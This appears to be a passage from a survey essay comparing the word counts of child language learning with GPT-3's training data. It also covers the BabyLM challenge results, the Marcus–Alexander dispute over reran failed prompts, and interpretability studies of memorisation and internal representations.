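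Researchers estimate how much language children hear by recording samples of the talk around them and extrapolating. Betty Hart and Todd Risley's 1995 study of American homes is probably the best known. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cites it for an average of about 6 million words a year, while Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, cites it for about 3 million in poorer families. Linzen also cites a 2015 study by Deb Roy's group of one MIT professor's child, who heard or said some 8 million words between the ages of 9 and 24 months, or 6.4 million a year. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) gives a range of 2 to 7 million a year, based on a 2017 study by Jill Gilkerson and others. The psychologist Michael Frank gives the widest range in *Bridging the data gap between children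 and large language models* (2023), where he suggests a lower bound of 100,000 words a month and a rough upper bound of a million, or 1.2 to 12 million a year.

If each rate stays constant until the age of 13, the estimates give these totals:

| Estimate | Words a year | Words heard by 13 | GPT-3's words for each word heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank, lower bound | 1.2 million | 16 million | 14,400 |
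| Gilkerson, low end | 2 million | 26 million | 8,700 |
| Hart and Risley, poorer families | 3 million | 39 million | 5,800 |
| Hart and Risley, average | 6 million | 78 million | 2,900 |
| Roy, one child | 6.4 million | 83 million | 2,700 |
| Gilkerson, high end | 7 million | 91 million | 2,500 |
| Frank, upper bound | 12 million | 156 million | 1,400 |

If a child hears 100 million words, the usual round figure, GPT-3 read 2,250 times as many. That figure fits a talkative household, and for many children the true ratio is several times higher. The ratio depends as much on age as on the choice of study. A five-year-old has heard between 6 and 60 million words by Frank's estimates, so GPT-3 read between 3,750 and 37,500 times as many. By 20, a keen reader may have taken in 400 million words, which lowers the ratio to about 560.

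Later models widened the gap. According to BabyLM, a research project on learning from small amounts of text, DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla was trained on more than 10,000 words for every word a 13-year-old has heard.

### Linzen's proposal

OpenAI did not dispute the comparison. Brown and colleagues listed "poor sample efficiency during pre-training" among GPT-3's limitations and cited a paper published the same month by Linzen, a cognitive scientist then at Johns Hopkins University. They thought contact with the physical world or better algorithms might help.

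Linzen was writing about GPT-3's predecessors. Google trained BERT on 3.3 billion words in 2018 and T5 on about 130 billion a year later. T5 scored more than 20 percentage points higher than BERT on SuperGLUE, a leading set of language tests, and came within a point of the score of people without special training. But the two models had similar designs and differed mainly in scale. Since the rankings did not account for the amount of training text, a model that learned well from tens of millions of words would have ranked below T5, and researchers had little reason to build one.

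Linzen also doubted that the high scores reflected human-like learning. Test questions usually came from the same source as the training questions, so a model could do well by picking up accidental patterns. After this training, BERT was likely to classify "the suspect followed the detective" as implied by "the detective followed the suspect".

Linzen proposed a second set of rankings, a "Generalization Leaderboard". All models in a ranking would train on the same text, and separate rankings would use smaller and smaller amounts, some below 100 million words. Experts would write the test questions, models would get little training on such questions, and researchers would repeat the tests in several languages. Linzen wanted models that learn language as people do, and he made no forecast about AGI.

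*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the numbers. It argues that if intelligence is how efficiently a system learns new skills, as Chollet defines it, the gap between people and machines becomes "a difference in kind rather than degree". This doesn't follow from the ratio alone. One student may need ten times as many lessons as another and still learn in the same way, and Chollet's formula scores both on a single scale. Testing whether machines learn differently from people requires training a model on only as much language as a child hears and seeing what it learns.

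### Models on a child's ration of text

Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman explained in 2022 how such an experiment could test the claim that children need inborn knowledge to learn some rule of grammar. If a model without that knowledge learns the rule, and has no other advantage over a child, then the knowledge is not necessary. If the model fails, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may lack something else that children have, such as eyesight. Success by GPT-3 would prove little, because reading 225 billion words gave it an enormous advantage over a child.

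Warstadt, Linzen and others have run the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest along these lines, since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. The organisers supply a collection that includes speech to children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles, but entrants may use other text.

One of the main tests, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. Individual people score close to 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), which reviews the contest and related work, puts the best scores at 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Both belong to GPT-BERT, the 2024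 winner, which learns by predicting the next token and by filling in hidden tokens from the words on both sides. A model with GPT-2's design, which only predicts the next token, scored 75% after 100 million words.

So a model can learn most of this grammar from the amount of language a child hears, and much of it from a tenth of that amount. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) concludes that models can generalise robustly in language from about as much data as a human gets. Bazin and colleagues disagree, because models do much worse on the constructions that linguists argue about. For example, to turn "the man who is tall is happy" into a question, a child moves the second "is" to the front: "is the man who is tall happy?" A learner who moved the first "is" would say "is the man who tall is happy?" Models trained on up to 100 million words do hardly better than chance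 on questions like this, and more text within that limit has not helped.

The training conditions were also less like a child's than the word limit suggests. Models may train on their text ten times, for a total of up to a billion words. A third of the 2024 winner's training text came from a collection that a much larger language model had generated, so the winner benefited indirectly from that model's training data. Only about 10% of the winner's text was speech to children.

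*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that scores that year rose strongly with the computing power entrants used, which is partly why the organisers introduced the limit of ten readings in 2025. With the limit in place, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports little connection between computing power and scores in the text-only categories. The winner on language tasks in the 100-million-word category was a diffusion model, which learns by restoring text from which varying amounts are missing. It averaged 58.4%, but GPT-BERT, which the organisers had retrained under the new rules for comparison, reached 63.0%. In the 10-million-word category, a model that concentrated on hidden tokens it found hard to predict won with 58.3%, one point above the best GPT-BERT. Three years of contests have produced better methods, but no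 evidence yet that a model can learn language as quickly as a child.

The 2026 round kept the same limits and added a category for English, Dutch and Chinese together, using part of a collection that covers 45 languages. Linzen had asked for tests beyond English. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), which appeared in September, describes two models that ranked sixth and seventh of the 55 then in the rankings. Models have learned a good deal of grammar from 100 million words, but very little about the world. One of the paper's two models had the highest score in the 100-million-word category on EWoK, a test of basic knowledge about the world, but it scored only 59.5%, and guessing gives 50%.

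The contest has also produced more direct evidence that models learn differently from children. One test compares the order in which a model learns words with the order in which children do. The correlation was negative for the organisers' GPT-2 model, which tended to learn early the words that children learn late, and one of the two high-ranking models showed no reliable correlation. Bazin and colleagues also report that models with GPT-2's design scored the same on BLiMP after 4.3 million words of conversation with children as after the same amount of Wikipedia, whereas a child would presumably have more trouble learning from encyclopedia articles alone.

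### Inborn structure

A common objection to the comparison is that a child does not start from nothing. Frank mentions the theory that babies are born with core knowledge, on which Chollet based his puzzles, and another theory that the structure of their brains leads them to acquire this knowledge quickly. On either theory, evolution gives children a head start that GPT-3 had to make up for with text.

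This is probably part of the explanation, but evolution could have passed on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which can store two bits each, or about 750 megabytes in total. The text GPT-3 read comes to about 600 gigabytes at two bytes per token, or 800 times as much. Most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain, and none of it can contain facts about chess champions or French vocabulary. If evolution accounts for the gap, it must be mainly because it gave humans a very good way of learning.

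That would help explain why children need so little language, but it would not make GPT-3 any more efficient. An AGI forecast depends on whether engineers can find a comparably good way of learning or use more data instead.

### Sight, action and conversation

Children also see and handle the things that people talk about. In his 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, and that the optic nerve carries about 20 megabytes a second:

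16,000 × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

He compared this with the roughly 2 × 10^13 bytes of text used to train a large language model of that time. The child had received more than 50 times as much data. The child's total is about 1,900 times GPT-3's 600 gigabytes, so counting bytes of vision instead of words almost exactly reverses the usual ratio.

LeCun used the figure to argue that text is too poor a source for learning how the world works. The figure is less useful for explaining how children learn language, because looking at the same wall for another moment adds many bytes but almost no information, and because children blind from birth still learn to speak fluently. Linzen had considered a similar objection in 2020. He doubted that any plausible amount of sight and touch could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion, but he thought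 researchers should test it.

The best-known test used recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months. Wai Keen Vong and three colleagues at New York University (2024) trained a model on 61 hours of these recordings to match the video frames with what people were saying at the time. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures, one of which showed a ball, the model chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In *A camera wearing baby taught an AI to learn words*, Vong suggests that the right type of data could narrow the gap between machines and people.

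The result is good evidence that a simple learner can learn to connect words with objects from a small part of one child's experience, without built-in knowledge of what the words mean. This is consistent with Bender and Koller's argument, because the model had pictures as well as text. But choosing a picture of a ball is only a small part of using language. The test covered only 22 categories, the model learned almost no grammar, and it received written transcripts, whereas a baby has to work out where one word ends and the next begins.

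Images have not helped models learn language more efficiently in the BabyLM contests. No entry that trained on captioned pictures beat the organisers' own models in 2024 or 2025. The 2025 contest also roughly imitated a child talking with adults by letting models learn from a larger "teacher" model. For example, a model could write the end of a story and get a score for it. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) report in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that none of these models outperformed the ones that only read text. The organisers have since stopped treating image training and learning from a teacher as separate categories.

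These failures are weak evidence against the idea that sight and conversation explain the gap. Only one team entered the picture category in 2025, and the ready-made image data it had to use may have held its model back. A captioned photograph also gives a learner much less to work with than an adult who looks at a dog, points to it and says "dog". Technology Networks' *Toddlers still learn language faster than AI* describes a framework by Caroline Rowland and others in which children learn by actively engaging with their surroundings, which no BabyLM model has been able to do.

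### Size, reading and facts

Model size may explain part of the gap. Brown and colleagues trained all eight of their models on 300 billion tokens, and the larger ones predicted new text better, so they learned more from the same amount of text. Since the brain has far more connections than GPT-3 had parameters, a network as large as a brain might need much less text.

At Stanford, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tested how far size can go when data are scarce. They limited their models to 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, which is close to what a child hears. With the usual settings, making the model bigger or rereading the text too often eventually made its predictions worse, because it began to memorise the text. The solution was to use about 30 times more weight decay, a setting that continually pulls the parameters towards zero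 and so discourages memorising. Prediction error then kept falling as the models grew, roughly according to this formula, where *N* is the number of parameters in billions:

error = 0.05 / *N*^1.02 + 3.43

As the model grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the 3.43 remains. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered this minimum. Kim and colleagues estimate that unlimited size and an unlimited number of models would together be worth 5.17 times as much data. That gain is useful but closes little of the 2,000-fold gap. Size could explain much more of the gap only if a different design made better use of it.

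To account for adults learning from reading, Frank allows for two or three books a week, or about 10 million words a year. Even then, GPT-3 had read hundreds of times as much as a 20-year-old.

A more serious difficulty is that GPT-3 and the child did not learn the same things. No ten-year-old can match GPT-3 at trivia, translation and computer code. Nobody could learn so many facts from 100 million words of family conversation, because the conversation doesn't contain them. A fair comparison would measure how much language each needs to reach the same level at the same task. For the grammar in BLiMP, the BabyLM results suggest that the gap is far smaller than a factor of 2,000. Most of GPT-3's reading presumably went towards knowledge that the child doesn't have.

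This doesn't remove the gap, however. As Frank points out, even a child who has heard very little language can learn the rules of a new board game at school. GPT-3's closest equivalent was few-shot learning, which models trained on about as much text as a child hears can't do reliably. Charpentier and colleagues looked into giving models some of the contest's tasks in a prompt without examples, instead of first training them on each task, but concluded that models trained on so little text don't learn reliably from prompts. They cite Catherine Olsson and others, who found that the internal mechanism for this kind of learning appears only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. That is roughly 20 to 40 times as many words as a child hears by age 13.

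### Training when text is scarce

Until recently, developers had little reason to use text efficiently, because they could always collect more. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power used for training grows fourfold each year, while the amount of text on the web grows by only 3%. Chinchilla's developers recommended increasing a model's size and its training text in the same proportion. The computing power required is proportional to the product of the two, so a fourfold increase is enough to double both. The demand for text therefore doubles each year, much faster than the supply grows.

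The simplest response to a shortage of text is to train on the same text more than once. Research by Niklas Muennighoff and others, which *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises, found that up to four readings are almost as good as new text, and that the benefit then fades quickly. If demand doubles every year, four readings would delay a shortage by two years. The fivefold saving from Kim and colleagues' methods would delay it by a little over two years on its own, but those methods also rely on rereading, so the two savings overlap. Kim and colleagues expect their saving to hold for larger amounts of text, though they tested only a tiny fraction of what developers use.

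Specialised subjects may offer larger savings. Kim and colleagues took a model that had finished its general training and trained it repeatedly on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. When they averaged several models trained this way, the result was better than training once on the full 73 billion tokens.

A contest called Slowrun gives every entrant 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing power. *q0* (2026) reports that its starting model, before any new methods were added, predicted text as well as a standard small model trained on a billion tokens. Researchers had therefore already made a tenfold improvement in data efficiency at roughly the scale of a child's experience. This suggests that GPT-3 used text inefficiently partly because its developers had plenty of it and chose to save computing power instead.

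### Three conclusions from one ratio

There is now good evidence that models learn differently from children. It comes mainly from the order in which models learn words, their trouble with forming questions, and how little it matters whether they train on family conversation or Wikipedia. Little of it comes from the ratio of the words GPT-3 read to the words a child hears.

Whether models are therefore poor theories of human learning depends on what a scientist wants from them. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) calls them a poor model of human language "for now", because children learn through constant interaction and from far fewer words. That is fair if the model is meant to describe a child. But by Warstadt and Bowman's reasoning, even a model quite unlike a child can show that a learner doesn't need some piece of inborn knowledge. Bazin and colleagues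 think BabyLM has neither proved nor refuted the case for inborn grammar.

Neither conclusion implies anything about when AGI will arrive. A machine that needed to read 2,000 times as much as a person could still do a person's work if enough text existed and someone could pay for the training.

Chollet predicted a shortage of text in 2020. If it came before the models were good enough, and nothing else could replace the text, the ratio would be relevant to a forecast. But developers have several substitutes, including images, text written by other models, and practice on problems whose answers a program can check. An inefficient learner depends more on these substitutes than an efficient one, so the ratio is a reason to take a possible shortage seriously. It does not show when the shortage will come or how much it will matter.

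The other possible connection is work for which little data exists in any form. A new employee may have to learn a company's unwritten procedures from a few examples, and a scientist may have only a dozen results from a new instrument. If much valuable work is like this, a machine that learns slowly will struggle with it however much it has read. But such work depends on how quickly the finished model learns a new task, and GPT-3 sometimes needed only a few examples. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, finds that language models are still mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. That finding is more relevant to a forecast of AGI than the number of words GPT-3 read in training.

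## The failed prompts run again on later models (2022–2026)

Critics had published the exact wording of prompts that GPT-2 and GPT-3 failed, so anyone could later try them on a newer model. The blogger Scott Alexander did this with fifteen of them in *My Bet* in June 2022. This led to a dispute with Gary Marcus about what it proves when a model stops making a particular mistake.

### Six prompts, then eighty

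Alexander expected image generators to lose most of their silly mistakes after a little more research, and a reader called Vitor bet him $100 that they would not. To support his prediction, Alexander gave the latest version of GPT-3 nine prompts from a list of GPT-2's failures that Marcus had published in January 2020. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strict the marking is. For example, GPT-2 had written that someone who grew up on Mykonos speaks fluent Creole, and the newer model said Greek.

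Alexander then tried six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in "GPT-3, Bloviator", and gave the later model 4.5 out of 6. It got four right, including the one about a table too wide for the doorway, where it took the legs off. It still had the lawyer with the stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court, but Alexander gave it half a mark for adding that this would not normally be appropriate. It got no marks for the last prompt, in which Penny advises a friend not to buy Jack a top because he already has one, and which the model continued with "He will like a bottom."

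Alexander concluded that these models might lack some kind of intelligence that people have, as Marcus claimed, but that Marcus's examples did not show it, because the next model got each of them right within a year or two.

Davis and Marcus responded by running the whole set again. On 7 June Davis and Marcus reported the results of 80 prompts on text-davinci-002, OpenAI's improved version of GPT-3, at a temperature of 0.7:

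| | Successes | Failures | Flawed | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 71 (45%) | 70 (45%) | 16 (10%) | 157 |
| 2022 | 40 (50%) | 32 (40%) | 8 (10%) | 80 |

They saw only a slight improvement in the totals, though they agreed that the new version was much less likely to give ridiculous answers or wander off the subject. Some answers had become worse. Given six frogs on a log, of which two leave and three join, GPT-3 had correctly counted seven in 2020, but the new version counted five. It also did worse on the walk to the bridge, which had been one of the most impressive successes of 2020. It worked out that the walker was in Gloucester but told him to continue north, away from the bridge.

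### Why the two scores differed

Alexander had retested only failed prompts, so the score could only stay at zero or rise. Even an unchanged model would have seemed to improve, because its answers vary from run to run. The 2020 results show how large this effect can be. Of the 75 prompts that Summers-Stay ran at two settings, GPT-3 did not succeed on 52 at the more random setting, but it succeeded on 27 of those at temperature 0. Retesting only those 52 prompts would have shown the success rate rising from zero to 52% with no change in the model, while retesting only the other 23 would have shown a fall from 23 successes to 18.

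At least two of Alexander's six prompts had this problem. The 2020 model had already given acceptable answers about the table and the cigarette at the setting the article did not quote.

The comparison by Davis and Marcus has a different weakness. Their 45% success rate for 2020 combines results from both sets of settings, but only Summers-Stay's used the same temperature as the 2022 run. GPT-3 succeeded 31% of the time with those settings, so the new version's 50% is a considerable improvement, though this comparison isn't exact because Summers-Stay's settings also penalised repeated words.

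Grading made a difference too. Both sides marked the same six prompts:

| Prompt | Alexander | Davis and Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Grape juice in the cranberry juice | Right | Flawed |
| Table too wide for the doorway | Right | Success |
| Lawyer with stained trousers | Half right | Failure |
| Present for Jack | Wrong | Failure |
| Clothes at the dry cleaner's | Right | Success |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Right | Success |

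Davis and Marcus's column totals 3.5 if a flawed answer counts as half a mark. The grape juice marks differ because the model gave different answers. In Alexander's run, the drinker took a sip to see whether the taste was ruined, while in Davis and Marcus's, the answer was that the drink would not taste great but would probably be fine. The two answers about the lawyer were almost the same, but Davis and Marcus's added that a court might allow a bathing suit in very hot weather, which they found wholly implausible.

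Davis and Marcus also marked more strictly in 2022 than in 2020. A success now had to have no errors of content and no significant errors of style, whereas before it had only to be reasonable, and they did not mark the old answers again. All four answers about the diner with cold soup and no spoon suggested asking the waiter for one, but they counted as failures because each also contained something odd, such as eating the soup with a fork. Counting them as successes would raise the total to 55%. A scale with three marks also can't show that a model's failures have become less absurd, which was the improvement Davis and Marcus noticed most.

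Neither rerun is strong evidence about the effect of size alone. Alexander called the new model bigger and credited "AI size" in his title, but OpenAI had also trained its newer versions of GPT-3 on people's examples and judgements of good answers.

### A bet that nobody took

Marcus answered Alexander within a day. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, he accepted that the probability of a right answer to any given prompt had gone up, at least between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But he cared about whether the same kinds of failure kept appearing, for example in physical and social reasoning or in keeping track of objects. He thought they did, because the systems still had no model of the world.

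Davis had just supplied a new failed prompt. Some researchers had found that GPT-3 did better on certain problems if the prompt ended with "Let's think step by step". On his first attempt to make this technique fail, Davis asked when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered that burying the cow would take a few hours and the birth of a new cow would take nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

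In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) tried the question in several other forms. In one answer, a vet revived the cow with a defibrillator, and in another she came back to life as a museum exhibit. When Davis asked *whether* the cow would ever be alive again, GPT-3 correctly said no. The word "when" assumes that she will be, and GPT-3 was prone to accepting false premises, as Summers-Stay and colleagues had also found. Davis said he had somewhat favoured failures when choosing which examples to publish. For instance, he left out about ten correct answers to one story.

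Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning in GPT-4 within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design with more data. He conceded that there might be fewer glaring errors per attempt, and that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make the model fail.

Alexander declined because he also expected them to find many failures. He had predicted that particular known mistakes would disappear in the next version or two, and Marcus did not much dispute this. Both predictions could easily be right. If a new model fails 5% of such prompts and the old one failed 40%, the new model must get at least seven out of eight of the old failures right, but two critics who try 200 new prompts in a day will still find about ten failures.

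They did disagree about what the failures meant. Alexander guessed that the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, a thousand times more than GPT-3, though he called the guess irresponsible. GPT-2 had reasoned badly and the much larger GPT-3 somewhat better, and he saw no reason in this to think that the improvement would stop short of human level. He also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. She got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3, though nobody would conclude that she was missing some part of the mind that adults have. One child is a very small sample. Her mistakes still show that silly answers alone are poor evidence that a mind has no model of the world, but they don't show that GPT-3 had one.

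Alexander was close to 50–50 on whether such a model would develop from more scale alone. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, so that it might beat a ten-year-old at questions like Marcus's. He was 90% confident that the first AGI would descend in some important way from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, but only 40% confident that it would need no further change of approach beyond additions such as sensors and longer inputs. Unlike his forecast about known mistakes, these forecasts could turn out to conflict with Marcus's view.

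### Did the models learn the answers?

A model may do well on a published prompt because its developers, or the web pages it trained on, supplied the answer. In March 2022 the economist Gary Smith suspected that OpenAI was supplying answers to GPT-3. In January he had asked it four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with one's eyes closed, and received contradictory answers, including "That depends. Do you have a TV?" When he asked twice more in March, it advised against it both times. Some evasive answers also became definite overnight. One day GPT-3 did not choose between a match and a bat for lighting a campfire, and the next day it chose the match. Smith had read that OpenAI employed about 40 contractors to label data, and concluded that they were correcting the answers by hand.

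OpenAI did use contractors, but they wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own, and OpenAI used this material to train it further. A company spokesperson said OpenAI did not hire people to edit generated answers. The overnight changes may have been due to chance, since someone who asked GPT-3 the campfire question several times in a row got both "A match" and "either a match or a bat". Smith later said he had been mistaken.

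This still left open whether the critics' prompts had entered the training data, and Marcus pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check. Alexander had tried to rule this out by testing a similar question alongside each of Marcus's, and reported no sign that the company had added the originals by hand.

The suspicion grew with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Someone gave it all fifteen prompts from Alexander's post, asking for short answers, and it got every one right. Readers immediately objected that the prompts were already famous. One of them reworded a couple and found that GPT-4 did just as well. When he asked which prompts Marcus had used, GPT-4 failed to produce the real examples. Another reader noted that most web pages quoting the prompts also quoted GPT-3's bad answers, so a model that merely copied its training text might well have repeated them. But Alexander's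 post had also included some good answers.

These checks make it unlikely that simple memorisation is the whole explanation, but they were few and informal. In the same discussion, GPT-4 wrongly identified the third word of a sentence, and one reader admitted missing the mistake. Marcus complained that without knowing the training set, people had "no way of anticipating which problems it will work on". According to the survey *GPTEval* (2023), he and Davis similarly objected to a 2023 study by Michal Kosinski because its test material was in the training data.

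Nobody seems to have published another rerun of all 80 prompts. Davis's *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists his tests up to July 2025, and the last one listed that used those prompts is from June 2022. A perfect score today would be hard to interpret because the prompts, the answers and the arguments about them have been online for years.

A sounder method is to test many wordings of each question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) does this with several standard tests, typically using seven to ten wordings with the same meaning. It classes a question as reliable for a model if the model answers every wording correctly, brittle if it answers only some correctly, and absent if it answers none correctly. If a model had memorised one published wording, the question would tend to be classed as brittle.

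### New failures of the old kinds

In January 2025 Marcus and Davis agreed that newer models no longer made GPT-3's specific mistakes, but argued that new mistakes kept appearing because no one had found a general solution. Their examples, quoted in Mind Matters' *Common sense is still out of reach for chatbots*, include one from the original set. An astronaut on the far side of the Moon can't see the Earth, but a preview version of an OpenAI model apparently answered that she could, as GPT-3 had in 2022.

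To win his bet with Vitor about image generators, Alexander needed one to draw at least three of five odd scenes correctly, such as a llama with a bell on its tail, with ten attempts at each. He claimed victory after three months, but professional graders judged only one scene correct. Alexander reported in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that in June 2025 GPT-4o drew all five at the first attempt, and Vitor conceded.

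In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but said it showed success on five public prompts, not a general ability to combine parts into wholes. He found half a dozen new failures in less than an hour, including a doctor carrying a bicycle that should have had no wheels. He predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty. But he had already published a harder prompt, with a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper, that it got wrong.

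### How often current models fail at easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how common such failures are in current models. The team, mostly from Google DeepMind, started with model mistakes that people had posted on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. Each question had to be easy for a person without special knowledge, and a wrong answer had to look absurd. At least one of five models from the first half of 2026 also had to get the question wrong at least once in four tries. The exam has 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in total.

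The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and reached 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit for a family of related questions only if a model was consistently right across the family and across repeated tries, the five averaged 85.8% and the best scored 92.4%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time has only an 89% chance of getting four independent questions all right. The lower figure therefore needn't indicate any further weakness, but the stricter score is still more useful to someone who wants to leave a model to work unsupervised. Because the team kept only questions that some model had got wrong, as Marcus and Davis had done, the top models probably fail less often on easy questions in general than on these.

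Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that Google offered $50,000 in prizes in a three-week contest to find tasks that leading models still fail.

Most of the remaining failures involve images, which GPT-3's critics could not have tested because the model could not process them. Kelly and colleagues found that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Longer reasoning helped models much less with such questions than with text.

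*HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder visual test, gives similar results. Accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%, and it stayed low even in models that did better overall. Before GPT-6 Astra was added, all eight models tested had failed the same 461 of the 2,876 questions in each of three runs. On those questions, the models seem to lack an ability, not just to use it unreliably.

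## Evidence from inside language models on copying and meaning (2021–2026)

Rerunning a failed prompt can show that a newer model answers better, but not how it produces the answer. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis made two claims about how GPT-3 worked. They compared its writing to cutting and pasting, and thought it had learned only how words relate to other words. Researchers have since tested the first claim by comparing models' output with their training data, and the second by measuring and altering the activity inside networks. OpenAI never published GPT-3's parameters, so nearly all the evidence from inside networks comes from other models.

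### How much do models copy?

Thomas McCoy, Tal Linzen and others tested the first claim most directly in 2021, using GPT-2 and some smaller models. They measured how much of each model's output also appeared in its training text, and compared this with the overlap for human writing that the model had not seen. The models were less original than people in small pieces of text, such as pairs of words, but their whole sentences were about as new as the human ones, or newer. The models still sometimes copied heavily, in some cases for more than 1,000 words.

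So cutting and pasting is a poor description of most of what these models write. It could still apply if the pasted pieces were phrases of two or three words, but people also write mostly in familiar short phrases. AI-written proofs of previously open problems are later evidence against the cut-and-paste description.

Researchers treat the copying of long passages separately, as memorisation. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) traces verbatim copying largely to passages that occur many times in the training data. It also describes a stricter category for text that a model can recite even though at most a small number of training examples contain it.

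Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured memorisation of 200 books in 14 models whose parameters are public. They moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each position they gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

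Each factor is the probability of the right token, given everything before it. The product is tiny unless every factor is close to 1. At 90% per token, the probability of a 50-token passage is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if *p* was at least 0.1%, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, and it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book when given only the opening words. The finding supports neither side's description of such models in the copyright lawsuits that prompted the research. Authors call the models copying machines, while companies say they contain only statistical correlations.

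Language models do not appear to need memorisation to write. *Apertus* (2025) describes two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose developers put passages from old books into the training text, some up to 128 times. They also left some tokens out of the training loss, so neither model was trained on a whole passage word for word. Neither model reproduced the passages, and the developers checked that this was not because its writing had broken down. If models wrote by pasting stored text, this method would probably have damaged their writing much more.

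### What a probe finds and what an intervention adds

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, which each layer of the network revises. A probe is a small program that researchers train to read a fact from those numbers, such as whether a box in a story is empty. If the probe is accurate on new stories, the numbers contain that information.

Probing can mislead in two ways. A sophisticated probe might compute the answer from traces of the input, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare their results with those from an untrained network. The information might also be present without affecting what the model writes. To test this, researchers change the model's internal numbers to encode a different fact, let the model continue, and check whether its output fits the new fact.

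Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, used both methods to test whether models keep track of a changing situation, which GPT-3 had failed to do when Kevin Lacker moved objects in and out of a box. They studied two older models, BART and T5, after further training on the kinds of text used in the experiment. Some texts listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. Others came from a text adventure game with keys, chests and doors. The probe had to recover the final situation, which the text usually did not state.

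| | One beaker | All beakers | One game object | Whole game situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9% | 0.4% | 74.5% | 11.3% |
| Assuming that nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The percentages are the share of cases in which the probe got every fact about the object or situation right. T5 clearly contained information about the outcome that an untrained network did not, but its advantage on a single beaker was modest, and the probe usually got at least one beaker wrong.

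For the intervention, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts that began with the same beakers, one emptying the first beaker and the other emptying the second. In T5's internal numbers for the first text, they replaced the part about the second beaker with the corresponding part from the other text. The combination should represent two empty beakers, though no actual text had produced it. T5's next instruction was compatible with both being empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two original texts, so the representation affected what T5 wrote.

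*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion by testing models' predictions instead of probing the models. It suggests that the models either did not capture the state of the described world or did not use it. The two findings are compatible if models have a rough record of the situation but use it unreliably. Li, Nye and Andreas acknowledged that the situations they studied were far simpler than Bender and Koller's coconut catapult.

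### Colours and directions

Julian Michael had imagined an octopus that learned from text how colour words relate to each other, and then needed to see only a few colours to identify the rest. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, found some support for the first step, learning the relations from text. They compared text-trained models' representations of colour words with a standard map of how similar colours look to people. The two corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

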